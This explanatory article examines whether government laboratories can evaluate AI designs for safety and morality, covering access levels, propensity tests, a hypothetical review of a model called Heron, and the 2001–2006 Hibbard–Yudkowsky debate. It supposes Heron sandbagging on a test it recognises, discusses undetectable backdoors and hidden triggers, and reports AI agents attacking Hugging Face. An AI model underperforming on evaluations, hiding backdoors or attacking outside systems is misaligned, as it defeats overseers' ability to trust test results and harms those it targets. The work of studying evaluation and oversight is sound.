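# Whether government laboratories can judge the safety and morality of advanced AI designs

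## What it means for a government laboratory to evaluate an AI design

In a government evaluation of AI, scientists who work for a state examine an advanced AI system to judge whether it is safe to build, release or use. The United States and the United Kingdom both set up testing bodies in 2023. The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its evaluators mainly test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

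Some proposals go much further and would have government scientists examine a design and judge both its safety and its morality before the developer may build it. People disagree about whether any government laboratory could do this, partly because "design", "moral" and "understand" each have several meanings when applied to a trained AI system.

### The state bodies

A government research laboratory does research for a state that owns, runs or mainly funds it. The best-known American examples are the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including Livermore and Los Alamos, which work on nuclear weapons, energy and basic science. Contractors run most of them as federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), a legal form in which the contractor serves a US agency and accepts limits on outside work. Other FFRDCs serve other departments. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for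 example, serves the Department of Defense.

NIST's centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It works through voluntary agreements with companies, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit covers unclassified tests of dangerous abilities and a search for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, but nothing on moral conduct.

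Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) have expertise in cyberattack and can handle secrets that a civilian centre cannot. The NSA and ten national laboratories joined a testing taskforce under NIST's centre in November 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey by more than 100 independent experts.

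### What the design of a trained system is

A second engineer can check a bridge's drawings before anyone pours concrete, and a second programmer can read the source code of ordinary software. General-purpose AI models are harder to check this way because they learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the layout of a large network of simple processing units, and write the procedure that trains it. The procedure feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and, when the network errs, adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that nobody writes by hand, and they determine most of what the finished model does.

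The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then rewards some outputs and penalises others, and developers usually alternate it with tests until the results satisfy them. In the last stage, integration, the developer adds filters, web access and "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan and use tools. In the report's terms, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

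A safety reviewer needs to define an AI design more broadly than the engineers' plan, as everything that determines how the system will behave: the architecture, the training data and method, the trained weights, and the tools and safeguards around the model. This includes even small settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a model's outputs. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports that changing the temperature, while keeping the weights the same, moved the rate of violations in its simulations by up to 48 percentage points.

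A reviewer could therefore have the complete plan and still not know what the model will do. Having the weights as well helps less than one might expect, because the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", in the survey's words, and models sometimes gain new abilities that nobody predicted.

### What a reviewer can examine

A design review judges a system from its plans, code, training method and internals, whereas a behavioural test judges it by what it does on chosen tasks, and the tester need not know why. A reviewer can also examine the developer's safety case, an idea taken from industries where failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the standard definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the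 case must conclude that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer followed the standards or ran the best available tests.

Each kind of examination needs access, which is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access options roughly as follows.

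| Access | What a reviewer can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | Query the released product, with safeguards and usage limits on | Safeguards hide the model's real abilities, and any warning comes after release |
| Black-box, before release | Query the unreleased model, sometimes with filters off or in a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests | No sample of questions covers the possible inputs; hidden triggers can escape notice |
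| Grey-box | See some internal signals and the probabilities behind each output; train the model further on the reviewer's own data | Only part of the internals is visible |
| White-box | Inspect and alter all the internal states; retrain the model towards an objective of the reviewer's choice | Highest risk of leaks, and reading the internals is still hard |
| Training records | See what went into the data, what the developer filtered out and how | Shows what the model could have learned, which may differ from what it did learn |

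A developer can provide white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. It can keep them on its own servers and let reviewers work through a controlled interface, or invite reviewers on site. Definitions of white-box access also vary a little. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, while Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model separately.

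In that work on forensics, the typical white-box investigator after something has gone wrong is the company that owns the model, and the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator. A government laboratory therefore tends to start with the weaker kind of access and depends on the developer for more. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is better than the public interface but still far short of access to the models' internals.

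In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an outside audit can support. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

### Capability, propensity and morality

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, such as writing working attack code. Whether it would write that code for a stranger with a plausible story depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when nothing forces its choice. Safety depends on both, and on what the system can access. According to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs developers to consider capabilities, propensities and "affordances", which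 are roughly the tools and permissions that a system has.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers prompted it badly.

Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities, and the tools are newer. In a standard capability test, the chance of success rises with the system's ability and falls with the item's difficulty, so more ability is never worse. A propensity, however, can be too low or too high, as when a financial adviser is too cautious or too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore extends the standard model by giving each test item a lower bound *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper bound *b*<sub>u</sub>. A system with propensity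 *θ* should succeed when *b*<sub>l</sub> ≤ *θ* ≤ *b*<sub>u</sub>, if nothing else affects the answer. The standard capability model is a special case of this extended model.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. One language model wrote the test items, and a second estimated the bounds without seeing the intended answer. The second model's estimates matched both bounds exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one step on 83.2%. This is a middling result for the measuring instrument, and it does not yet show how any particular AI system behaves.

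Ten of those 28 propensities are values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. A high score on tradition only describes the AI. Judging whether the AI is moral also requires a standard, and at least three different ones are in use.

One way to judge an AI system's morality is to check whether it follows a written rule, such as a law or the developer's own specification. This is the easiest kind of morality to test, but a system could pass while following a wicked rule.

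Another is good moral reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence as the ability to act on moral principles, but they score reasoning, by checking whether a model picks out the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, attaches reasons to them, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when it needs more information. The philosopher Joshua May, who wrote a paper in *Nature* with Google DeepMind researchers and others, defines competence differently. According to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, performance means producing acceptable answers, and competence means producing them because of the considerations that matter.

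Researchers disagree about how well current models reason about morality. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that frontier models' marking schemes for moral cases capture 83–89% of the considerations in human-written schemes, and argues that the pessimists have overstated their evidence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares 13 models and finds that some give lofty justifications for choices that do not live up to them. Both findings can be true, because a model can list the right considerations and then act on something else. A model's written moral reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it will act well.

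The remaining standard is that the system hold the right norms, which someone has to specify. Libert and colleagues argue that there is no correct target where people's values legitimately differ, so they test for consistency, a minimum that any target would require. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent detects a chemical leak while under instructions to wait for legal review. They reword the scenario without changing any morally relevant fact, and separately vary the severity of the leak. Across three such scenarios, none of nine frontier models behaved consistently, and rewording alone shifted the rate of a given choice by as much as 99 percentage points. Passing would not have shown that a model was good, because a reliably callous model could do well on most of their measures.

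### Who has to understand the design

Government understandability is the requirement that government experts be able to understand an AI design before its developer may build or use it. People who argue about this requirement do not always mean the same thing by "government".

Whether a government can understand an AI design depends on who counts as the government. Elected officials understand almost no modern technology themselves and ordinarily rely on advice. For the state's own experts, the obstacles are staffing and secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Better hiring and fuller disclosure could fix these problems.

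The condition might also fail because nobody understands the design, including the developer. Disclosure would not help then, because the developer would have no explanation to disclose. Only research into how models work would help. Today's models partly fit this case, because their developers understand the training procedure quite well but the resulting weights rather poorly. These cases are worth keeping apart because the fact that senators cannot follow the mathematics does not show that physicists at Livermore cannot.

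### One model under review

Suppose a company has trained a model, Heron, and wants to start selling it in six weeks as an agent that monitors chemical plants. A government laboratory agrees to review it.

The company begins by sending documents on the architecture, the post-training rules and the topics it kept out of the training data. The laboratory needs people who can read these critically, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The documents show that the company filtered out papers on nerve agents, but not whether Heron learned the chemistry from the remaining data.

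When the reviewers test Heron through the ordinary interface, it refuses every question about nerve agents. This reflects its training to refuse and doesn't show what it knows. The reviewers ask for the helpful-only version and get it, but it answers badly. Heron may not know the answers. Perhaps the questions were clumsy, and a little further training on chemistry would bring the knowledge out. Heron may also have recognised the test and underperformed. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and the international survey found that it had become more common.

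The laboratory wants white-box access to investigate that last possibility. The company fears theft and offers supervised sessions at its own offices instead. The reviewers accept, so they rely on the company's machines and on its assurance that the model they test is the one it will release. Their time is also short. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

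Next they simulate a leak at a plant where the operator has ordered Heron to wait for legal review. Heron nearly always shuts the valve when the scenario is worded one way, but nearly always waits when the same facts are worded differently. The company's rulebook requires Heron to obey the operator, so by that standard waiting is correct. Two ethicists the laboratory consults think waiting is indefensible when there is a school downstream, and a third disagrees. The laboratory has to decide whether to report a moral failing, an inconsistency, or only the numbers.

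The company then files a safety case arguing that Heron is safe for plant monitoring because it lacks dangerous chemical knowledge and a filter catches whatever it does have. The reviewers can challenge either premise. They can also check the scope and ask what happens when a customer connects Heron to its purchasing software, which the safety case doesn't cover. Their conclusions will not stay valid for long, because the company plans an update for the month after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

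Finally, somebody has to act on the report. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can release Heron even if the report is unfavorable. If the law required the laboratory's approval, the same report could stop the sale, so the company, its rivals and some ministers would have reason to pressure the people writing it.

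## The first debate: Hibbard's proposal for state review and Yudkowsky's objections

An early debate about state review of AI designs ran from 2001 to 2006, before anyone had an advanced design to review. It took place mostly on internet mailing lists for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Bill Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote visualisation software. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that hoped to build a safe AI itself. Both wrote of "the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence starts to grow very fast. They agreed that a badly designed AI could be disastrous for humanity but disagreed about whether a government could help.

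### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a book-length theory of how to build a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI and advised against turning any of it into law. He expected that Congress would enforce whatever sounded plausible to it and that the result would be "completely unworkable". Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In his theory, safety depends on what the AI wants, and designers who have to restrain an AI against its will have already failed.

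Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance. An inspector can fairly easily confirm that a self-replicating nanotechnology device encrypts its own blueprint, as one set of guidelines recommended. Confirming that an AI's programmers were honest with themselves when they explained its goals to it is much harder. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring such honesty to one requiring modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. A programmer who doesn't understand modularity will write code that looks modular but probably isn't.

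Yudkowsky argued that a review board could do some good without understanding AI better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But he thought the board would also cause chaos by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He preferred to rely on what he saw as a tendency for the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects.

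### Hibbard's critique and the six assumptions

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. He argued that rich organisations will own the largest machines and choose their values, no matter who has the breakthrough ideas. Corporations will choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected government and an agency that monitors AI development, could make these organisations protect everyone else. He had in mind something like the existing rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

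In his reply of 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky focused on mistakes rather than bad intentions, arguing that few people want to destroy the world on purpose but someone might do it by accident. He listed six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. One was that government workers can look at an AI design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe. Another was that a design contains variables that officials can understand and connect to social outcomes, and that the builder's interests conflict with society's over these variables. He wrote that without such variables there is nothing worth voting on.

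Yudkowsky admitted that he, like government officials, could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He also said he might treat the whole matter as ordinary politics if an AI could not rapidly improve itself and there were "governmentally understandable variables" that mattered to disputed outcomes.

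On 11 May 2003, Hibbard replied by comparing AI to nuclear power, where the public expects government workers to regulate the design and operation of plants. He didn't claim that AI would be simple to regulate, but under his proposal officials wouldn't need to follow the machine's reasoning. They would only need to control its initial values and make sure that it learned accurately. Its teachers would go through the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons.

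In his longer message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard answered the charge that government employees are too stupid to understand AI designs. He pointed out that some had worked on the Manhattan Project and others were finding cures for diseases. He added that it would be up to designers to satisfy the regulators, and that if some clever designers refused to cooperate, others just as clever would agree. He accepted that AIs would eventually design other AIs beyond any regulator's understanding, and at that point he would trust safe AIs to check each other's designs. Humans would therefore review only the early machines, and a mistake in that review would carry over into all the later ones.

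### The draft regulation

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enforceable detail, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard responded in his draft of 29 May 2003, warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

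Hibbard's rule required any machine that learns, and that can carry out at least N mathematical operations a second, to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. A reinforcement value is what a learning system tries to obtain more of. Hibbard counted a system as learning if its responses to inputs change over time. He defined human happiness as the output of a recognition program, which experts in human behaviour would train to detect happiness in faces, voices and body language.

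Hibbard wanted N high enough to exclude ordinary computing but low enough to include any machine much more intelligent than a person. He guessed 10<sup>15</sup>, based on the opinions of various experts. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they didn't learn. Owners of other harmless programs above the limit could apply for individual exemptions, with inspections to confirm how they used the programs. Courts would settle disputes with help from expert witnesses.

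Hibbard described a strict and a looser way to enforce this. Under the strict version, the government would ban all learning machines above N except those in its own single safe-AI project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The project could employ people from private companies and run competing designs, and its huge resources would draw talent away from outlaw projects. Fast chips would detect when someone had joined them into large clusters and stop working without an inspection certificate. The government could also restrict sales of these chips to inspected computing centres. The police would recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people and some of them will take bribes or fall out. Treaties would extend the limits abroad, with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

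The looser version would also allow licensed projects outside the government. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that each design complied with the rule.

In both versions, the National Academies of science and engineering, which advise the US government, would oversee the review of every design. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky names a national laboratory as a reviewer in these messages. Hibbard comes closest when he uses the Manhattan Project, which created the Los Alamos laboratory, as a model. The Academies work mainly through committees of experts and do not run weapons laboratories. In his draft, Hibbard specifies who would supervise the review, but not where the government would find the staff and machines to analyse a design.

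### What one modern chip does to the threshold

In 2003 a speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second seemed remote. It was 25 times the speed of one facility of the kind where Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first, which then ran at 4 × 10<sup>13</sup>. It also fell within the range of estimates for human-equivalent computing. According to *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the requirement at 10<sup>16</sup>, while other estimates ranged from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>.

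Nvidia's published specifications for the H100, an AI chip it launched in 2022, give about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training. One chip therefore roughly equals N, and newer chips are faster. Hibbard thought chips at 10<sup>12</sup> would be plenty for ordinary users and that the technology of the day would reach its limit at about that speed. He meant his rule for a few giant projects, but today it would cover any university department with one server full of such chips. His chip controls would start even lower, at N divided by 10,000 or 1,000, which is 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup>.

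A later American rule counted the total computation used in training instead of the speed of the machine. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes President Biden's executive order of 2023, in force until January 2025, which made developers report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A machine running at exactly N would need

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>11</sup> seconds,

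or about 3,200 years, to get there. Finishing in 100 days would take nearly 12,000 such machines at full speed. This is much closer to the sort of project Hibbard wanted to catch.

A limit on total computation also goes out of date, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reviewing thresholds regularly for this reason. Hibbard saw the risk too, and listed among his "wild cards" a project that reached human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. Someone who understands AI has to keep updating the limit, even though its apparent appeal is that an official can apply it without that understanding.

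### The mannequin objection

Yudkowsky attacked the draft the day Hibbard posted it. Hibbard's message of 30 May 2003 quotes him as saying that a happiness drug would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seek whatever its recognition program scored as happiness, and a tiny happy-looking doll takes fewer resources to make than a happy person. The machine would also appear to inspectors to work, because it would make people happy as long as it lacked the power to replace them or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

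Hibbard replied that this described a crude reflex and that an intelligent machine would be different, because intelligence consists of a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions. Such a machine would learn to connect human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom and worthwhile work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that babies start by loving their mothers for warmth and milk, and that those simple values grow into much richer ones. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would defeat any definition of value based on something observable. The SIAI's own guidelines avoided the problem by leaving words like "good" undefined, which let designers interpret them as they liked.

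The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's idea as an example of failure in a draft book chapter. The example now involved microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to rule the world would not mistake a smiley face for a human being. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 that a machine does not get to review its own code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because the machine *is* the code. His fuller explanation survives as a long quotation in Hibbard's message of 15 June 2006.

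Yudkowsky argued that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as the programmer intended. Suppose a machine learns from 15 examples: three human smiles, marked positive, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked negative. Let *f* be the rule "accept human smiles" and *g* the rule "accept anything shaped like a smile". Both rules give the same answers on all 15 examples, so the training data cannot show which one the machine has learned. The machine then sees 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. Rule *f* accepts only the two human smiles, but *g* also accepts the three smiley faces. A more intelligent machine will distinguish smiley faces from human smiles more clearly, but if it learned *g*, it will still accept both.

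Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. By then he had changed his design so that the machine would keep learning to recognize happiness from people's agreement, instead of having that recognition hard-wired. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, since the machine could produce tiny loudspeakers that voiced approval.

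Yudkowsky has the stronger argument. Hibbard gives good reasons to think that an intelligent machine would know what people mean by happiness, but the regulation must also make the machine pursue it, and his reply assumes that it would. Yudkowsky's example shows that training can produce the wrong rule without anyone noticing, though not that it always does. That possibility is enough to defeat a regulation that treats the right training signal as proof of safety.

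A second problem with writing the design into law was that the theories were still changing. By 2004 Hibbard had begun to revise his, adding people's agreement as another source of reinforcement. This would arguably have broken his own 2003 rule, which allowed only one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that he no longer held to the ideas of *Creating Friendly AI*. If Congress had enacted either man's theory in 2003, by 2006 it would have been enforcing a design that its author had revised or abandoned.

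### Whether the objection reaches all state review

Yudkowsky's mannequin example refutes Hibbard's rule, but it does not show that state review is useless. His reply was in a sense a design review, since he found a serious flaw in a one-sentence specification within hours, without access to any machine. A government scientist with the same skill could have done the same. The task was easier because Hibbard had stated the machine's goal openly, whereas the weights of a trained model contain no such statement.

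In the draft of 29 May, the reviewers check whether designs comply with the regulation, so even a competent panel would have had to approve the machine that makes mannequins. Three days earlier, Hibbard had said that designers would have to satisfy regulators of the *safety* of their designs. Reviewers with that task could ask what the machine would do once it was able to manufacture faces, and refuse permission until they had a good answer. This requirement is close to the modern safety case, and judging whether designers have met it takes much more expertise than checking a design against a rule.

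Hastings-Woodhouse's more recent plan for a single US government project resembles Hibbard's strict version. A board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models, and the project would have to present a safety case at formal checkpoints. The plan does not prescribe a single value for every machine.

More broadly, Yudkowsky objected that the people in charge would be incompetent and would not know it. On 29 May 2003 he wrote that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He also wrote that democracy gives its officials an illusion of infallibility. Samantha Atkins (2003), another member of the list, had already complained that the vast majority of Americans barely understood simple algebra and could not find Iraq on a map.

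These remarks concern legislators and voters, whereas Hibbard wanted scientists to do the reviewing. They still apply to his plan to some extent, because Congress would write the standard that the scientists used. They would apply less to a law that told expert reviewers to judge safety and let them choose the method.

Yudkowsky's own test for review boards is a better way to judge whether expert review is worthwhile. Under this test, a board does some good if at least one leading project is less competent than the board. In 2001 he doubted that this would happen often, because the best researchers would lead the field. But in May 2003 he warned that people with enormous amounts of computing power might build an AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing. If that can happen, computing power may put a careless project in the lead, and a board of moderately good scientists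 could catch errors that the project missed. A board could still do the harm he feared by forcing bad ideas on good projects, but that harm is smaller if the board can demand evidence or withhold approval but not dictate the design.

Yudkowsky's argument about verification is stronger. He did not believe any law could be both objectively checkable in court and sufficient to guarantee a friendly AI. But Hibbard never offered a guarantee. He called regulation the best of several bad alternatives and thought unsafe AI was almost certain without it. That estimate was only his judgement, but it is fair to ask for a comparison with unregulated development.

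### The consent of the governed

Hibbard's second argument for state control did not depend on how well officials understood AI. In the draft of 29 May, he wrote that people resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe outcome for it should also ask for its consent. He expected some rich and powerful institution to create the first superhuman machine, whose values would reflect the institution's. He wanted that institution to be a democratic government, watched by an active public movement.

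This is a reason to give the public authority over AI even if officials judge designs poorly, but it cannot make them better judges. The strict version is also open to Hibbard's own critique. He had warned that governments would build machines to gain political and military power, yet he proposed letting one government build the only machines above N and review them itself, with the National Academies as the main outside check.

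Hibbard later put more weight on openness. In *Open Source AI*, he argued that developers should publish their designs so that as many intelligent people as possible could look for flaws, and that the National Academies should advise politicians. Government scientists would then be among many reviewers.

Yudkowsky believed that AI needed a very particular kind of design and that most others would be fatal, but he opposed using the law to require it, which left a gap in his own position. On 10 May 2006, Hibbard asked him whether the SIAI meant to build its AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce its design. Hibbard had already argued in his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the state would step in regardless. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent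 on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it.

### Sudden or gradual progress

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the same lists, thought the dispute was mainly about timing. In a "hard takeoff", a radical insight lets one system improve itself so fast that nobody has time to respond. In a "soft takeoff", developers approach true AI gradually, and he thought government regulation and careful peer review might be relevant only in that case. Most of the SIAI's writing suited a hard takeoff, and most of Hibbard's a soft one. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

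Hibbard agreed that if the change came too quickly, there would be no point worrying about regulation because it would be too late. But he expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because a machine would need long experience to use its intelligence well. He also thought regulation would be counterproductive before the first breakthrough. In *Open Source AI*, he predicted that people would first get used to computers that talk and robots that do household jobs, and that this would start a real political debate.

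Events so far fit the gradual version better, since government testers have been able to examine successive generations of models. A later system might still improve itself faster than a laboratory can test it. Gradual progress is also necessary but not sufficient for effective review, because frequent updates to a model can make a review outdated before it is finished.

### Goertzel and Pitt's doubts about government control

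In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought governments were unlikely to restrict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. They considered the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment" separately, using the term for an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is close.

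They argued that governments could not sensibly ban anything before that moment, because early AI brings economic benefits and nobody can draw a sharp line between a harmless program and a step towards AGI. A workshop of about a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for the difference but reached no definitive conclusion. An inspector would also struggle to stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing an approved statistical method with a more powerful learning algorithm.

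After that moment the benefits would be too obvious to give up. Some countries would keep developing AI while others negotiated, and a ban that many countries broke could give the lead to "rogue nations" with less interest in safety. Other governments can detect a nuclear test from far away, but Goertzel and Pitt thought secret AI work would be much harder to find. Hibbard had called the problem of unregulated countries "disturbing" in 2003. He mostly hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing and that the richer democracies would develop advanced AI first.

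Most of this is an argument against bans. A government that reviews designs can still let its companies build and sell AI, so it gives up less by acting alone than one that bans AI. But review takes time, and Goertzel and Pitt asked whether even ordinary regulation would push development abroad or underground.

The difficulty of defining which systems to regulate is a problem for Hibbard's draft. He defined learning as a change in a system's responses over time. Developers now usually train a model and then fix its weights before release. His rule clearly covers the computer that trains the model, but arguably not the finished product that the public uses.

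Hibbard's forecast about detection has been more accurate than theirs. He expected the important projects to be detectable because they would consume enormous resources and many people would know about them. Training a leading model now takes an installation so large that a government can find it, but a copy of the trained model's weights is much easier to hide.

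## Whether government must understand an AI design in order to oversee it

In 2003 Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard for assuming that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. Some people who agree with Yudkowsky conclude that government should leave AI development alone. Others conclude that nobody should build or release a system until the government's own experts can understand it, a requirement called government understandability.

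### The argument for the requirement

The argument starts from what it means to approve something, and its parts come from several authors.

1. Approving an AI system means judging that it is safe enough.
2. That judgement needs grounds that do not depend on the applicant's word.
3. Tests alone cannot supply those grounds when failures are rare or when someone has hidden them.
4. The only other independent grounds come from understanding the design.

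If all four premises are true, a government that doesn't understand a design shouldn't approve it.

The first premise, that government must understand an AI design in order to oversee it, is nearly true by definition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* holds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. An official who can't follow that explanation can confirm that the developer sent one but can't judge whether it is sound.

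Emma Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, defends something like the second premise. She writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. She argues that there is no real enforcement if those companies employ all the competent auditors. Her argument supports using examiners who are independent of the companies, but they could work at a university or a nonprofit as well as in government.

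Two examples that support the third premise come from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. Some Go programs have ratings more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet his research group showed that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. The ratings, which summarise results in ordinary games, did not reveal this weakness. Russell's second example is that someone who trains a network for a customer can plant an undetectable backdoor, so that a specially engineered input produces whatever output the attacker wants.

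The backdoor example also casts doubt on the fourth premise. If a backdoor is undetectable, a reviewer can't find it even by reading the finished network, and would need to have watched the training, as Hibbard's embedded inspectors would have done.

The fourth premise also overlooks containment. A reviewer who has inspected the security of a model's computing environment has some reason to think the model can't reach the internet, even if it tries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment", meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. But the company also says that the incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. Alignment becomes more important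 once a model has wider access to the world. The fourth premise is therefore weak for a model confined to a laboratory but much stronger for an agent connected to customers' email and bank accounts.

### The democratic argument

A separate argument is that people who bear a risk should be able to get an explanation of it from someone answerable to them. If only the developer understands a system, the public has to accept the explanation of a company it can't vote out.

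In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that overseers need the power to bind the company, funding that it can't take back, and standards that it can't change for convenience. Both belong to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta launched in 2019. They say overseers should also publish their decisions so that people can criticise the decisions and hold the overseers accountable. An official who approves a system without understanding it would struggle to give the public anything to criticise except the company's own reasons.

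Yoshino and Lemos write about boards that oversee companies alongside legislation, and they want members from many countries. Their case supports having an independent and accountable explainer, but it doesn't show that the explainer must be a government scientist. A minister's scientific advisers could rely on outside experts. But someone in that chain has to understand the risk and have no stake in the approval.

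### What clean tests can prove

How much the government needs to understand depends partly on how far testing can go without understanding. Suppose a laboratory runs *n* independent trials, chosen to resemble real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make the clean record only 5% likely:

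(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The last column below applies each bound to a product that handles ten million tasks a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
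|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

Whether three million trials are practical depends on the task. If each trial takes a minute, a thousand copies of the model can finish them in about two days. If each is an eight-hour job like those companies now give to agents, ten thousand copies would need 100 days, and the laboratory would still have to check three million long records for failures.

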